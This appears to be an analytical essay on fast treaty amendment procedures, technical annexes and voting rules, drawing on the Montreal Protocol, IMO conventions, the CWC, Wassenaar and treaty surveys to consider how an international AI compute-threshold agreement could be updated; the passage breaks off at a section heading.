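# Fast Amendment Procedures and Technical Bodies in International Agreements, and Their Use for AI

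## How treaties are normally changed, and the faster routes

An amendment procedure sets out how the members of an international agreement may change it. Normally, states negotiate new text and each state then ratifies it, often after a vote in its legislature, to confirm that it accepts the new obligation. Fast amendment procedures shorten or drop ratification for parts of an agreement, typically its lists, numerical limits and technical annexes. Many rely on a technical body, a standing group of experts or officials that assesses, proposes or makes the changes. The *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1987), the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) and the Wassenaar Arrangement, through which a group of states coordinates export controls on arms and sensitive technology, each use a different kind of fast procedure.

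Agreements need fast amendment procedures when they name particular things. A ban on "dangerous chemicals" would rarely need updating, but it would be too vague for a customs officer to apply. An officer can apply a list of named chemicals, but the list goes out of date as soon as chemists make something new. Participants in the Wassenaar Arrangement agreed from the outset to review their lists regularly "to reflect technological developments". An AI agreement would also have to name particular things, such as a kind of chip, a capability or a size of model, in a field that changes from month to month.

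An amendment procedure affects both how quickly a treaty can change and how much control states keep. The update lag is the time from a formal proposal to the date the change takes legal effect. The sovereignty cost is the control a state gives up over its own obligations, policy or secrets by joining. Most ways of shortening the lag also raise the sovereignty cost, because they take away some state's chance to refuse or delay.

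This section uses the example of a compute threshold, which is the number of floating-point operations (FLOP) above which a law or agreement bans an AI training run or requires a licence or monitoring. One FLOP is a single arithmetic step, such as multiplying two decimal numbers, and the total gives a rough measure of a training run's scale. Ten thousand chips, each running at 10¹⁵ operations a second without pause for 100 days, would perform about 8.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Export-control lists already use a similar threshold for hardware. According to the National Law Review's *EU export control list update* (2026), the European Union first added chips with a "total processing performance" of 6,000 or more in 2025, and in 2026 it extended the controls to certain data-centre chips rated 1,600 or more.

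### The default rules

The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a 1969 agreement on how states make and change treaties, supplies amendment rules for treaties that have none of their own. Article 39 lets the parties amend a treaty by agreement and applies the ordinary rules for making treaties to that agreement. An amendment is therefore legally a new treaty and goes through the same stages as any other. For treaties with many parties, Article 40 also requires whoever proposes an amendment to notify all the contracting states. Each of them has the right to take part in deciding what to do about the proposal and in negotiating the text.

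Bélanger and Morin (2023), in *Treaty amendment procedures*, a survey of environmental agreements, take every such procedure apart into three components. Adoption is agreement on a text. Entry into force is the point at which the text acquires legal effect. Coverage is the set of states that it then binds. Drafters can set each of these separately, and the Vienna Convention has a default for each:

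- Adoption needs the consent of every state that took part in drawing up the text or, at an international conference, the votes of two thirds of the states present and voting.
- Entry into force happens on whatever terms the amending text lays down. If it lays down none, every state that negotiated it has to consent first.
- Coverage extends only to states that have themselves accepted the amendment. A party that does nothing keeps its old obligations.

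By default, an amendment binds only the states that accept it, because a state takes on treaty obligations only by its own consent. As a result, the treaty splits into versions. The old text still governs relations between a state that has accepted the amendment and one that has not. A state that joins later normally takes the new text, but the old text applies between it and the states that have not accepted the amendment. The Stockholm Convention on persistent organic pollutants shows how far this can go. It started in 2001 with 12 prohibited substances, and its members later added more. By Bélanger and Morin's count, Australia had accepted none of 20 additions, India eight and China 11.

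Ratification is slow partly because governments want it to be. The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, explains in *Conventions* that the practice began when communications were slow, as a check on envoys who might exceed their instructions. States keep it because it gives them time to pass the necessary legislation and meet their constitutional requirements before they commit themselves. For instance, a government with no power to issue licences could not carry out an amendment that requires companies to hold them.

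Amendments take longer to come into force when a treaty has more parties. Older shipping conventions required two thirds of the parties to accept an amendment, and the number of parties had usually grown since the convention came into force. A convention that started with 25 parties and grew to 120 would need 80 acceptances for its first amendment. Between 1966 and 1973, governments adopted six sets of amendments to the 1960 convention on safety of life at sea (SOLAS), and IMO reports that none ever received enough acceptances to take effect.

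Amendments to IMO's own founding treaty have fared little better. One adopted in November 1991 came into force in December 2008, according to i-law's *Amendments to the IMO Convention Relating to the Institutionalization of the Facilitation Committee*. Another, adopted in November 1993, came into force in November 2002, according to i-law's *The Ratification of Maritime Conventions*. The rules fixed only the last twelve months of each wait. It took the other sixteen years and eight years to collect acceptances from two thirds of the members. Neither amendment looks like one that governments would have fought over for that long (the first wrote a committee into the treaty), which suggests that inattention can delay an amendment as much as opposition can.

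### One change, five routes

Suppose 60 states have an AI agreement that requires a licence for any training run above 10²⁶ FLOP. On 1 March 2030 one party proposes lowering the threshold to 10²⁵, arguing that developers can now achieve with that much compute what used to take 10²⁶. Forty-five states agree and 15 do not.

Under the default route, the proposing state notifies the other 59. After a year of talks, all 60 meet in conference, where 45 vote for the amendment, more than the 40 needed for a two-thirds majority, and the text is ready for ratification. The conference must also decide how many ratifications will bring the amendment into force, since otherwise it would need all 60, including the 15 opponents. Suppose it chooses 40. Ratification then takes time, because one supporter faces an election, another has no room in its parliamentary calendar and a third must first pass a licensing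 law. If the fortieth ratification arrives in 2035, the lower threshold takes effect that year for 40 states. It does not bind the 15 opponents or the five supporters that have not ratified, so a laboratory in any of those 20 states still needs no licence for a run of 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

**Majority adjustment.** If the agreement used the Montreal Protocol's rule for changing limits on chemicals it already covers, the secretariat would have to circulate a proposal at least six months before the meeting. The parties would first have to try for consensus. If they failed, two thirds of those voting could adopt the change, provided that they included a majority of the developing-country members and a majority of the rest. The decision would bind everyone and take effect six months after the treaty's depositary, the office that keeps its official records, sent it out. If the parties adopted the new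 threshold at their yearly meeting in November 2030 and the depositary sent notice in December, it would apply from June 2031 in all 60 states, including the 15 that voted against it, without ratification by any parliament.

A proposal made in July would have missed the six-month deadline for November and waited another year. The faster route also covers only adjustments to existing controls. To add something new, such as a rule for computing used after training, the parties would have to amend the treaty, as members of the Montreal Protocol do when they add a chemical.

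**Tacit acceptance.** Governments at IMO invented this route in response to the SOLAS failure. An adopted amendment takes effect on a set date unless enough governments object beforehand. According to IMO, governments have two years to object to amendments to most of the technical annexes of the 1974 SOLAS convention, and a committee may cut that to one. An amendment fails if more than a third of the governments object, or if governments with at least half of the world's merchant tonnage do. Amendments now generally come into force within 18 to 24 months. If the parties to the AI agreement adopted the lower threshold in November 2030 and 15 of the 60 objected, the objections would fall short of a third, and at that pace the threshold would take effect between May and November 2032.

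Under tacit acceptance, a government that does nothing is bound by the amendment, whereas under ratification it would not be. The five supporters that forgot to ratify are therefore now covered. Whether the 15 are covered depends on the coverage rule the drafters choose. Bélanger and Morin distinguish opt-out clauses, which let a state that objects avoid the change and stay in the agreement, from clauses that bind every party once the change is in force.

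**Technical change to an annex.** The CWC's amendment clause, *Article XV Amendments*, has a special track for administrative and technical matters. The Director-General, who heads the convention's secretariat, has 60 days to evaluate a proposal. The Executive Council, a smaller body of member states, must send out its recommendation within 90 days of receiving the proposal. If it recommends approval and no state objects in the next 90 days, the change is approved and takes effect for all parties 180 days after the Director-General notifies them. With no gaps between them, the last three periods add up to 360 days, which would put the lower threshold into effect on 24 February 2031.

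But a single objection sends the proposal to the full conference of members at its next session, and 15 states in the AI agreement are ready to object. The track is therefore fast only when no state objects. It is still much less demanding than the CWC's full amendment procedure, under which one vote against defeats a proposal, and every state that voted for a successful one must ratify it.

**Revision of a non-binding list.** The 60 states might have a non-binding list instead of a treaty, as in the Wassenaar Arrangement. Its decisions are made by a plenary that normally meets once a year, in December, and acts by consensus, so any participant can block them. The World Trade Organization (WTO) describes those decisions as politically binding, and each government carries them out under its own law and at its own discretion. The decisions don't need ratification, so the delay comes from domestic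 rule-making instead. According to the Wassenaar Arrangement's *Control Lists* page, the date when changes take effect may vary from state to state.

In the EU's last round, that delay was about eleven months. The Wassenaar plenary agreed its changes in December 2025. Mondaq's *EU Tightens Controls On Emerging Technologies* (2026) reports that the European Commission adopted a matching regulation on 14 September 2026, after which the Council and the European Parliament had two months to object. The regulation took effect on 20 November, according to the National Law Review. At that pace, a threshold that the 60 states agreed in December 2030 would apply in the EU from November 2031, but they could not agree one if 15 states were opposed.

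| Route | When the lower threshold takes effect | Fewest states that can stop it for everyone |
|---|---|---|
| Default, by conference | 2035, for 40 states | 21 of 60 |
| Majority adjustment | June 2031, for all 60 | 21, or half of either the developing or the other members |
| Tacit acceptance | May to November 2032, for 45 or 60 | 21, or fewer if they hold enough tonnage (or its AI equivalent) |
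| Technical change to an annex | February 2031, for all 60, if nobody objects | 1 can force a decision by the full conference |
| Non-binding list | November 2031 in the EU, if nobody blocks | 1 |

The dates are only as reliable as the invented calendar they are based on, and the default date is a guess. Even so, the four faster routes finish within two years of one another. They differ far more in who can refuse a change, and a single determined opponent can remove the speed advantage of two of them.

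### Annexes and technical bodies

Drafters put fast-changing matter in an annex so that one of these procedures can apply to it while the main text stays under the slow one. The main text sets the main rules (who must license, who inspects, what happens to a violator), and the annex sets the values those rules use. Annexes have a second advantage where a procedure allows opt-outs, because, as Bélanger and Morin point out, differences between parties do less harm in quotas, schedules and technical standards than in the structural obligations and institutional rules of a treaty's core.

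The lists and limits in annexes determine how much a state has promised. For this or a similar reason, the negotiators of the CWC kept some annex provisions off the fast track. Under Article XV, parts of the annex on confidentiality and the definitions that relate only to challenge inspections, which one state can demand of another, cannot be changed simply because no state objects. A compute threshold would be hard to classify because it has a technical rationale but also determines which companies in which countries need a licence. States with large AI developers would have good reason to argue that it is part of the core agreement.

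Technical bodies have different powers in these procedures. Some only advise, as under the Montreal Protocol, whose members must base adjustments on scientific and technical assessments but decide on the adjustments by vote. Others propose changes, as the subsidiary bodies of the Wassenaar Arrangement do when they prepare recommendations for the plenary. The CWC's Executive Council has more power, because its recommendation becomes the rule unless a state party objects. Fewer bodies can decide on changes themselves. The European Commission comes close when it updates the EU's export-control list. However, as the National Law Review explains, it may add only what member states have already committed to control, and the Parliament or the Council can object.

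Political scientists distinguish pooling, in which states decide together by a rule under which some of them can lose, from delegation, in which they hand the decision to a separate body. The majority adjustment in the invented agreement is pooling, because the 15 outvoted states took part in the vote. If the agreement had instead let a panel of engineers set the threshold anywhere between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ every quarter, that would be delegation. The lag could shrink to weeks, and no government would have a vote on the result. Pooling now seems the better description of treaty amendment. Scholars once listed amendment among the powers that states delegate, but Bélanger and Morin report that later research found few, if any, real instances of delegation in amendment procedures.

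## Why states would accept changes they cannot block

In the invented agreement, the majority adjustment let 45 states lower the compute threshold for the 15 that had voted against it. Those 15 had signed a treaty containing that rule, and it isn't obvious why a government would. The usual explanation is that a state expects to lose less from sometimes being outvoted than from letting every member block every change.

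### The cost of agreeing and the cost of losing votes

The economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock made this comparison for citizens choosing a constitution, in *The Calculus of Consent* (1962). Their chapter *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions* concerns one member of a group of N people, who has to choose how many members, Nₐ, must agree before the group can act. Every choice of Nₐ brings two expected costs:

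- External costs, C(Nₐ), are the harm he expects from decisions that go against his interest. They are highest if any single member can act for the group. They fall as Nₐ rises and reach zero at unanimity, since he would refuse anything that hurt him.
- Decision-making costs, D(Nₐ), are the time and effort that go into reaching agreement. They rise with Nₐ, and very steeply as it approaches N.

He should choose the Nₐ at which C(Nₐ) + D(Nₐ) is smallest. That number will often be between one member and all of them, and the argument gives a simple majority no special status.

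Decision-making costs rise steeply near unanimity because of holdouts. If a decision needs everyone's consent, each member can demand the whole gain from it in return for agreeing. Buchanan and Tullock's chapter *The Costs of Decision-Making* gives the example of towns where a fifth of the neighbouring owners can block an exception to the zoning rules. Getting consent from 80 per cent of owners is much easier than getting it from all of them, because the applicant can turn to someone else if one owner asks too much. These costs increase with group size under any rule, but most of all under unanimity. Bélanger and Morin apply the same reasoning to treaties and add that a state's reputation suffers when it has to oppose a change publicly or opt out of it.

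The theory also explains why states might accept votes on some subjects and refuse them on others. Buchanan and Tullock expect a member to insist on near-unanimity, or to prefer no collective decision at all, when a decision could do him severe damage. A government might therefore accept a two-thirds vote on a list of chemicals but refuse to put a compute threshold in a treaty unless it had a veto. They also argue that members bargain less hard when the group splits one large decision into a series of small ones. Yearly changes to an annex do roughly that, so a state that holds out can gain less each time than it could in a general renegotiation of the treaty.

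### A worked example

Suppose ten states consider a useful update, and each backs it with probability 0.9, independently of the others. Under unanimity, the update has a 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 per cent, chance of passing. If seven votes are enough, it has about a 99 per cent chance of passing (0.057 + 0.194 + 0.387 + 0.349, the probabilities of exactly seven, eight, nine and ten votes).

If each of the 42 states in the Wassenaar Arrangement independently had a 90 per cent chance of agreeing to a change, all 42 would agree only about 1 per cent of the time. For unanimity to be as likely as not, each state would need to be more than 98 per cent likely to agree. If each state's chance were 90 per cent, a two-thirds vote would fail less than once in 100,000 attempts.

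Under unanimity among ten states, a single state never has to accept an update it opposes, but 55 per cent of the time it backs an update that then fails. Under the seven-vote rule, it backs a failed update less than 1 per cent of the time, and about 9.5 per cent of the time the others adopt one it opposes. If a wanted update benefits the state by G and an unwanted one harms it by L, the seven-vote rule is better for it as long as L is less than about 5.7 times G. With 42 states and a two-thirds rule, the limit rises to about nine times G. So giving up the veto makes more sense as membership grows, though a state that expects very large harm from a single bad update should still keep it.

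The weak point is the assumption that states vote independently. Governments read the same technical assessments, belong to alliances and have companies that gain or lose together, so their votes are correlated. Each government also tends to vote the same way from year to year. If each of the 42 states voted at random each year, they would reach unanimity by luck after about 84 years on average. But a real objector, such as Russia when it blocks changes to the Wassenaar lists, will probably have the same reason to object next year.

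The table shows how the ten-state example changes when some members vote as a bloc. Each state outside a bloc still backs the update independently with probability 0.9.

| How the ten states vote | Unanimity | Seven of ten |
|---|---|---|
| All independently | 35% | 99% |
| Four as a bloc that is 90% likely to agree | 48% | 90% |
| Two blocs of five, each 90% likely to agree | 81% | 81% |
| Three as a bloc that is 20% likely to agree | 10% | 58% |
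| Four as a bloc that is 20% likely to agree | 11% | 20% |

Friendly blocs make unanimity easier to reach because fewer separate decisions can go wrong, but they weaken majority rule because a bloc of four can stop an update that needs seven votes. With two equal blocs, the two rules give the same result. In the last two rows, which matter most for a contested update, the chance of success under the seven-vote rule drops from 58 to 20 per cent when the hostile bloc grows from three states to four. So in a real agreement, it often matters most whether enough states dislike an update to block it.

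Predictable blocs also undermine the reason for accepting the rule. Buchanan and Tullock assume that a member choosing a voting rule cannot tell whether it will usually win or lose. They concede that their analysis has little relevance where permanent coalitions are predictable and one of them starts with a clear advantage. Suppose a state expects to oppose four updates in five, while each of the other nine states backs any given update with probability 0.9. That state gains from the seven-vote rule only if a wanted update helps it more than about six times as much as an unwanted one harms it. Most governments in that position would want a veto. Similarly, Bélanger and Morin infer from environmental treaties that dominant states seem reluctant to accept agreements that others can amend without their assent.

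This problem is acute for a compute threshold. The threshold applies to every state on paper, but in practice it restricts only states with developers able to reach it, and those states can already guess how they would vote on lowering it.

### Flexibility under uncertainty

States might still give up the veto if they know too little about the future to be sure which rules will suit them. Koremenos, Lipson and Snidal (2001), in *The Rational Design of International Institutions*, assume that states design institutions to further their own goals. Among other features, they examine control, which they study through voting rules and vetoes, and flexibility, or how an institution adjusts to new circumstances.

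"The Rational Design of International Institutions" distinguishes two kinds of flexibility. Adaptive flexibility lets a member respond to a shock while the rules stay the same. For instance, an escape clause might permit a temporary tariff when steel imports surge. Transformative flexibility lets members change the agreement itself, through clauses that provide for renegotiation or make the agreement expire. Commodity agreements, for example, typically lapse after five to seven years unless the members negotiate new terms.

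An expiry date puts pressure on a state that would otherwise block every change, because that state loses the whole agreement if talks fail. But every other state loses it too, which would be a lot to lose in an AI agreement if the states disagreed only about a threshold. Fast amendment of an annex is a narrower form of transformative flexibility.

In *Rational Design in Motion*, Thompson adds "means flexibility", which leaves states some choice in how they meet a commitment. He argues that it copes especially well with uncertainty because it has both adaptive and transformative properties. An AI agreement could require developers to keep a certain risk below an agreed level by whatever method works. Such a rule might need fewer updates than a list of required safeguards, but it would be harder to verify.

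The value of flexibility depends on what states are uncertain about. Koremenos and colleagues distinguish uncertainty about the state of the world (what an action will cause), about behaviour (what other states are doing) and about preferences (what other states want). Flexible rules help with uncertainty about the state of the world. For example, members can lower a threshold when developers need less compute. But a state that suspects another of training models in secret needs inspections, which a faster amendment procedure cannot replace.

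However, uncertainty doesn't clearly favour giving up the veto. Koremenos and colleagues also assume that states are risk-averse and worry about adverse effects when they create or change institutions. A government that cannot predict what AI systems will do in five years has reason to want a threshold that can move, but just as much reason to fear that other members will move it in a way that hurts its interests. I expect most governments would keep the veto unless the agreement limits how far a vote can move the threshold, for instance by letting members change it by majority only between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ FLOP.

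### Sovereignty costs, and the dispute over consent

Much of L, the cost to a government of an unwanted update, is a sovereignty cost. The mildest sovereignty cost is a bad outcome on one question, such as a threshold lower than the government would have chosen. A larger one is the loss of authority over a whole subject, such as which of its companies need a licence. The most serious affects a state's relations with its own citizens and its control of its territory, as when foreign inspectors can enter a data centre. Political scientists generally expect sovereignty costs to be low in technical matters and high in national security, and a compute threshold is both a technical and a national security matter.

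A state that accepts fast amendment mainly gives up authority over a subject, and it can lose more after it joins. A government that agreed to license training runs above 10²⁶ operations may find a few votes later that it has to license runs a hundred times smaller. Koremenos and colleagues report that states have deep-seated worries about such losses, including whether international agencies will expand their authority over time.

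Buchanan and Tullock point out that the most a citizen can lose to a bad local government is the cost of moving elsewhere. Opt-outs and withdrawal clauses similarly limit what a state can lose under a treaty, so it can accept a weaker veto. But each opt-out leaves a gap in the agreement. One laboratory in a state that has opted out may be enough to defeat the purpose of an AI threshold, whereas a few more tonnes of a banned chemical from one country would matter less.

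Lawyers disagree about how much weight a state's consent deserves. In *The Consent Problem in International Law* (2011), published in a law review as *Against Consent* (2012), Guzman argues that because any state can reject any proposed rule, only changes that benefit every affected state succeed. He calls the resulting bias towards the status quo cumbersome and argues for more law that does not depend on each state's agreement.

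Guzman's premise is a little too strong, because the winners can often pay the losers to agree. Laurens, Hollway and Morin (2023) note in *Checking for Updates* that China and India at first refused to ratify the Montreal Protocol because it offered developing countries no financial or technological assistance. The two countries had about 35 per cent of the world's population, and in 1990 the parties amended the protocol to provide funding. Payment was slow and expensive, but it brought in states that no majority vote could have compelled to join. It is less clear whether payment would work for AI, because a state that thinks its security depends on a larger training run might accept no sum that others are willing to pay.

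The opposite worry is that weaker states with small diplomatic services could acquire obligations they never agreed to. Bélanger and Morin describe this fear, citing the lawyer Laurence Helfer's work on nonconsensual lawmaking. The danger seems greatest under tacit acceptance, where a ministry with two people covering a dozen technical committees can miss the deadline to object.

Consent also has a practical benefit that a vote lacks, because a government may apply a new limit badly or not at all if its legislature never accepted it. For AI, this seems to me the strongest argument against Guzman's position, because a licensing rule depends almost entirely on the developer's home government.

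Meyer (2008), in *Soft Law As Delegation*, describes another way around the veto. If every state can hold up an amendment to a binding agreement, states can make the agreement non-binding instead. Breaking from the old rule then has milder consequences, so states with a large stake in the subject can adopt a better one alone, and others may follow. Under some conditions this produces more efficient rules. Meyer acknowledges that it also sacrifices some of the procedural fairness that comes from treating states as equals, since the states with the largest stakes make most of the changes. For AI, those would probably be the states with the largest developers, which may want looser rules than everyone else.

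### A state that expects to pull ahead

Suppose one member expects AI to make it much stronger than the rest. Today it can sincerely promise to accept tighter limits later, but once it is ahead it will gain from blocking them, and the other members can foresee this. Political scientists call this a commitment problem, and James Fearon and Robert Powell have used it to explain why a declining state may go to war rather than trust a rising state's promises. Treaties can sometimes hold a rising state to old terms. Koremenos and colleagues note that Japan and Germany have been unable to reverse the 1944–45 decision that kept them from permanent seats on the Security Council. An old compute threshold, however, favours the leader. If its developers learn to do more with less computing power, a threshold that stays at 10²⁶ restrains them less every year, so the leader only has to block updates for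 its limits to loosen.

Agreeing on majority voting in advance removes the leader's veto, but the leader can still look for allies to block an update (in the 60-state example it needs 20), opt out if the treaty allows it, or withdraw. Let g be what it gains by escaping the update, r the damage to its reputation from opting out, and w the benefits it loses by withdrawing. Under consensus, it can block the update and lose almost nothing. Under majority voting, if it cannot find enough allies, it accepts the update only when g is less than r or, where no opt-out exists, less than w. Escaping the update therefore does the leader more harm than it would under consensus, which can be enough to make it accept when g is modest but not when g is very large, the case that most worries people about AI. Majority voting also moves some of the conflict to the founding negotiations, where a state that already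 expects to lead will demand a veto or stay out. The best time to agree on majority voting is before anyone knows who will lead, and for AI that time may have passed.

### What the theory leaves open

Buchanan and Tullock's theory implies that some majority is best for each state and each subject, but their curves have no numbers on them, so the theory does not show whether that majority is two thirds, nine tenths or everyone. It also does not give the sizes of r and w, which determine whether an outvoted state complies, opts out or leaves. The best evidence is what states have done after losing, or expecting to lose, a vote.

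That evidence is hard to interpret, because states with a majority rule often avoid using it. Bélanger and Morin describe consensus "in the shadow of voting rules", in which delegates work out how a vote would go and settle accordingly. If a treaty's members have never voted, the voting rule may still have led to its updates, or the members may simply have agreed. Researchers can sometimes tell which by looking for changes that a state opposed at first and then let through.

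It is also unclear how much of the delay is due to the procedure. Laurens and colleagues argue that governments have limited capacity to process information and usually prefer what has worked before, so they adapt a treaty only when strong new information contradicts what its drafters expected. In their data on 371 environmental agreements, treaties with more developed institutions and design features that anticipate change tended to change more often. So did treaties with unexpectedly few ratifications or many new members. These associations may not be causal, because states that expect to revise a treaty probably make it easier to revise. The 1977 convention against the hostile use of environmental modification has never been adapted, although new techniques have appeared since. If inattention explains cases like this one, a standing body that has to report every year might speed up changes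 even where every state keeps its veto.

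## What surveys of hundreds of treaties show

Two surveys of environmental agreements provide evidence on which amendment rules states have chosen, a question the theory of voting rules leaves open. Environmental agreements suit this kind of study because states have signed hundreds of them, and many regulate lists of named species or chemicals.

Bélanger and Morin collected 691 legally binding environmental agreements that three or more states signed between 1857 and 2015. They read each one for rules on the adoption, entry into force and coverage of amendments, and found such rules in 335. The other 356 fall under the Vienna Convention's defaults. Some agreements have one procedure for the main text and another for the annexes, so the 335 contain 491 procedures, of which 163 apply only to annexes.

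Bélanger and Morin found only one amendment clause in agreements made between 1875 and 1944, and it was in a 1911 convention on North Pacific fur seals. After that, about a third of new agreements had one until the end of the 1960s, and almost 70 per cent did by the early 2000s. Over the same period, states did not make the clauses any easier to use.

### Who can refuse a change

The 491 procedures combine their rules in 52 different ways. Bélanger and Morin reduce these to four families according to what a single unwilling state can do:

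- **Hard Veto.** One state can stop the change for everyone. The 2013 agreement on marine oil pollution in the Arctic needs the written agreement of all parties, and an amendment takes effect 120 days after the last of them reports that it has finished its domestic procedures.
- **Soft Veto.** One state can block adoption, but once it has let a text through it can only keep itself out. Under the 2001 treaty on plant genetic resources, the parties present must adopt an amendment by consensus. It takes effect when two thirds of the parties have ratified it, and only among those that have. A government can therefore avoid a quarrel by joining the consensus and then never ratifying.
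- **Soft Majority.** One state cannot block adoption, but it can keep itself out. The 1992 UN climate convention lets three quarters of the parties voting adopt an amendment if consensus fails. Three quarters of all parties must then accept it, and it binds only those that do.
- **Hard Majority.** One state can neither block the change nor stay in the agreement without it. Under the 2006 tropical timber agreement, members that have not accepted an amendment within 90 days of its reaching the required support cease to be members.

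In the 60-state AI agreement, 45 states, exactly three quarters, want a lower compute threshold. Under the climate convention's rule, they could adopt it, but it would bind none of them until all 45 had ratified it, and the 15 opponents could ignore it.

| Family | Procedures | Average amendments per treaty | Median number of parties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard Veto | 166 | 0.87 | 8 |
| Soft Veto | 100 | 0.62 | 13 |
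| Soft Majority | 193 | 2.75 | 38 |
| Hard Majority | 30 | 1.40 | 30 |

These add up to 489 because Bélanger and Morin did not classify two procedures with unclear adoption rules. The two veto families make up 54 per cent of all procedures, so more than half let any one state stop a change to the treaty.

Only 16 of the 30 Hard Majority procedures can bind a state that never agreed and does not leave. Most of those cover minor matters. Under the International Plant Protection Convention, for instance, an amendment accepted by two thirds of the parties binds all of them only if it creates no new obligations. A few procedures allow more serious changes, but Bélanger and Morin found no case in which the parties had used them. The Montreal Protocol's parties, by contrast, have repeatedly used their binding majority rule to make adjustments.

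### How often the parties amended

Bélanger and Morin had amendment records for 664 of the 691 agreements. Parties had amended agreements without a procedure 0.10 times on average, and agreements with one 1.42 times. Most of that gap arises because parties had amended a larger share of the agreements with a procedure. Among agreements amended at least once, the averages were 2.33 and 5.58, which implies that parties had amended about 4 per cent of the agreements without a procedure and about 25 per cent of those with one.

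The differences between the families are harder to interpret. Parties amended Soft Majority treaties about three times as often as Hard Veto treaties, as expected if removing the veto makes change easier. But they amended Soft Veto treaties less often than Hard Veto ones, even though a Soft Veto amendment doesn't need every state to ratify it. The type of material being amended probably explains part of the pattern. Annexes hold the material that changes faster, and about 45 per cent of Soft Majority procedures apply only to annexes, compared with 25 per cent in the other families.

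### Unequal powers keep the veto

Bélanger and Morin measure inequality between parties as the richest party's share of the group's total GDP minus the share it would have if all parties were equally rich. A group of ten states whose richest member has a third of the GDP would score 0.33 − 0.10, or 0.23. The median score is 0.23 for agreements with an amendment procedure and 0.30 for those without one. When unequal parties do include a procedure, they are more likely to choose a Hard Veto. A quarter of the agreements with a Hard Veto score above 0.51, while in the other families the top quarter starts at 0.30 or lower.

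Based on these figures, Bélanger and Morin argue that dominant states avoid agreements that others can amend without their assent. The United States and Russia fit this pattern, since Hard Veto procedures are unusually common in the agreements they have joined. China's agreements lean towards Soft Majority, but this is weak evidence of what China would accept on AI. China has joined far fewer agreements than the other states compared (90 against an average of 174), and most of them are large agreements, where majority rules are common anyway.

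### The Stockholm Convention's two defaults

The Stockholm Convention has both an opt-out and an opt-in rule for the same lists of chemicals. Under the treaty text in the University of Oregon's database, a new listing takes effect one year after the depositary announces it, for every party that has not refused it. A party can instead declare that new listings will bind it only if it ratifies them, starting 90 days after each ratification. The depositary's running record, the United Nations' *Stockholm Convention on Persistent Organic Pollutants*, shows that 18 of the 186 parties had such a declaration in May 2026, including Australia, Canada, China, India and Russia.

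The table follows one chemical, the flame retardant HBCDD, which the parties agreed to list in May 2013. The dates come from the United Nations record, and those for India and Argentina are 90 days after each country deposited its acceptance.

| Party | How the listing could bind it | Took effect | Months after adoption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most parties | Silence | November 2014 | 18 |
| European Union | Silence, but it objected at first | April 2016 | 35 |
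| China | Ratification | December 2016 | 43 |
| India | Ratification | March 2021 | 94 |
| Argentina | Ratification | April 2023 | 119 |
| Australia | Ratification | Not by May 2026 | – |

The EU objected two days before the listing would have bound it, because its legislation on HBCDD still conflicted with the decision. It promised to accept the listing in August 2015 but missed that date because its internal procedures ran late. Even under an opt-out rule, a large party that supports a change can therefore fail to be bound on time if its domestic law isn't ready.

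The two defaults also produced very different results for the three chemicals that the parties listed in 2023. The listings took effect in February 2025, according to the secretariat of the Stockholm Convention. Of the 168 parties that are bound by a listing unless they refuse it, six refused at least one: the EU, the United Kingdom, Norway, Singapore, Thailand and Ethiopia. The United Nations record does not show that any of the other 18 parties accepted these listings. Those 18 chose to be bound only by listings they accept, so they may be more reluctant than the rest. But two of them, Canada and South Korea, accepted several earlier listings years late, which looks more like slow paperwork than opposition.

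Of the three countries in Bélanger and Morin's example of uneven acceptance, only China has accepted more listings since. It ratified the 2015 and 2017 listings in March 2023, and the Hong Kong Environmental Protection Department's *Stockholm Convention on Persistent Organic Pollutants* describes the 2019, 2022, 2023 and 2025 listings as still under review. By a count from that document's list, China has accepted 16 of the 25 chemicals added since 2009. India deposited all eight of its acceptances on one day in December 2020 and has accepted none since.

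Australia still has no acceptance on record. The Australian Department of Agriculture's *Stockholm Convention* explains that the Australian parliament must ratify each chemical separately. Yet Australia does control some of the listed chemicals. *THREE PFAS CHEMICALS BANNED THIS WEEK* (2025), a notice from the New South Wales Environment Protection Authority, reports a national ban on PFOA, PFOS and PFHxS, all listed in the convention. Treaty records therefore understate how far the limits have spread, although Australia could repeal its ban without breaking any obligation to the other parties.

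When states opt out of an amendment, the share of state pairs still under the old text is also larger than the share of states that opted out. Bélanger and Morin point out that a treaty among six states contains 15 pairs. If two of the six refuse an amendment, the old text still governs nine of those pairs. In the 60-state AI agreement, 15 refusals would leave 780 of the 1,770 pairs, or 44 per cent, under the old threshold.

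### What goes with more frequent change

Laurens and colleagues followed their 371 environmental agreements from 1945 to 2015 and counted amendments, protocols (additional treaties attached to the original) and amendments to protocols. Parties had changed 141 of the agreements at least once.

Their method, event-history analysis, models how long a treaty lasts before its parties change it. The hazard is the chance that the parties change the treaty at a given moment if they have not changed it since it was signed or last changed. A hazard ratio of 2 for some feature means that treaties with it have twice the hazard of treaties without it, with the other measured features held constant. Laurens and colleagues used a version that restarts the clock after every change, which suits treaties because a first change probably makes another more likely.

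| Predictor | Hazard ratio | What it compares |
|---|---|---|
| Original signatories that have not ratified | 26 to 42 | None of them missing against all of them missing |
| States that joined later | 1.4 to 1.5 | Each one-unit rise in the logarithm of their number |
| A clause on amendments or additions | About 2 | Clause against no clause |
| A regular meeting of the parties | 1.7, not statistically significant | Meeting against no meeting |

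The figure for non-ratification looks very large only because it compares two extremes. If the share of missing signatories rises by ten percentage points, the hazard rises by about 40 to 45 per cent. Doubling the number of later members raises the hazard by about 30 per cent, assuming natural logarithms.

New members can change a treaty, as they did with the 1946 whaling convention. Ten countries concluded it to manage whale stocks for hunting. By 1982 it had 37 members, many with no interest in whaling, and the members amended its schedule to set commercial catch limits at zero. A state that founded an AI agreement with a few allies would have to consider who might join later and vote on its annexes.

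When Laurens and colleagues analysed amendments and protocols separately, the hazard ratio for having an amendment clause rose to 5.2 for amendments, but they found no significant link between clauses and new protocols. Regular meetings became significant in the separate analyses, with ratios of 3.4 for protocols and 4.6 for amendments, and also when the researchers removed extreme cases from the full sample. One such case was MARPOL, the convention on pollution from ships, which has more changes than any other agreement in the data but was coded as having no intergovernmental committee. Its parties amend it through a committee of the International Maritime Organization, so it may be less of an exception than it appears in the data.

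Treaties that provided for scientific or stakeholder committees, or for public participation, did not change more often than other treaties, and in the analysis of amendments alone they changed less often. Laurens and colleagues are cautious about the lower frequency of amendments because it disappears in other versions of the model. The measure also puts a public consultation clause in the same category as a standing panel of scientists, so it is a poor test of whether a strong technical body speeds up changes.

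### Selection, speed and security

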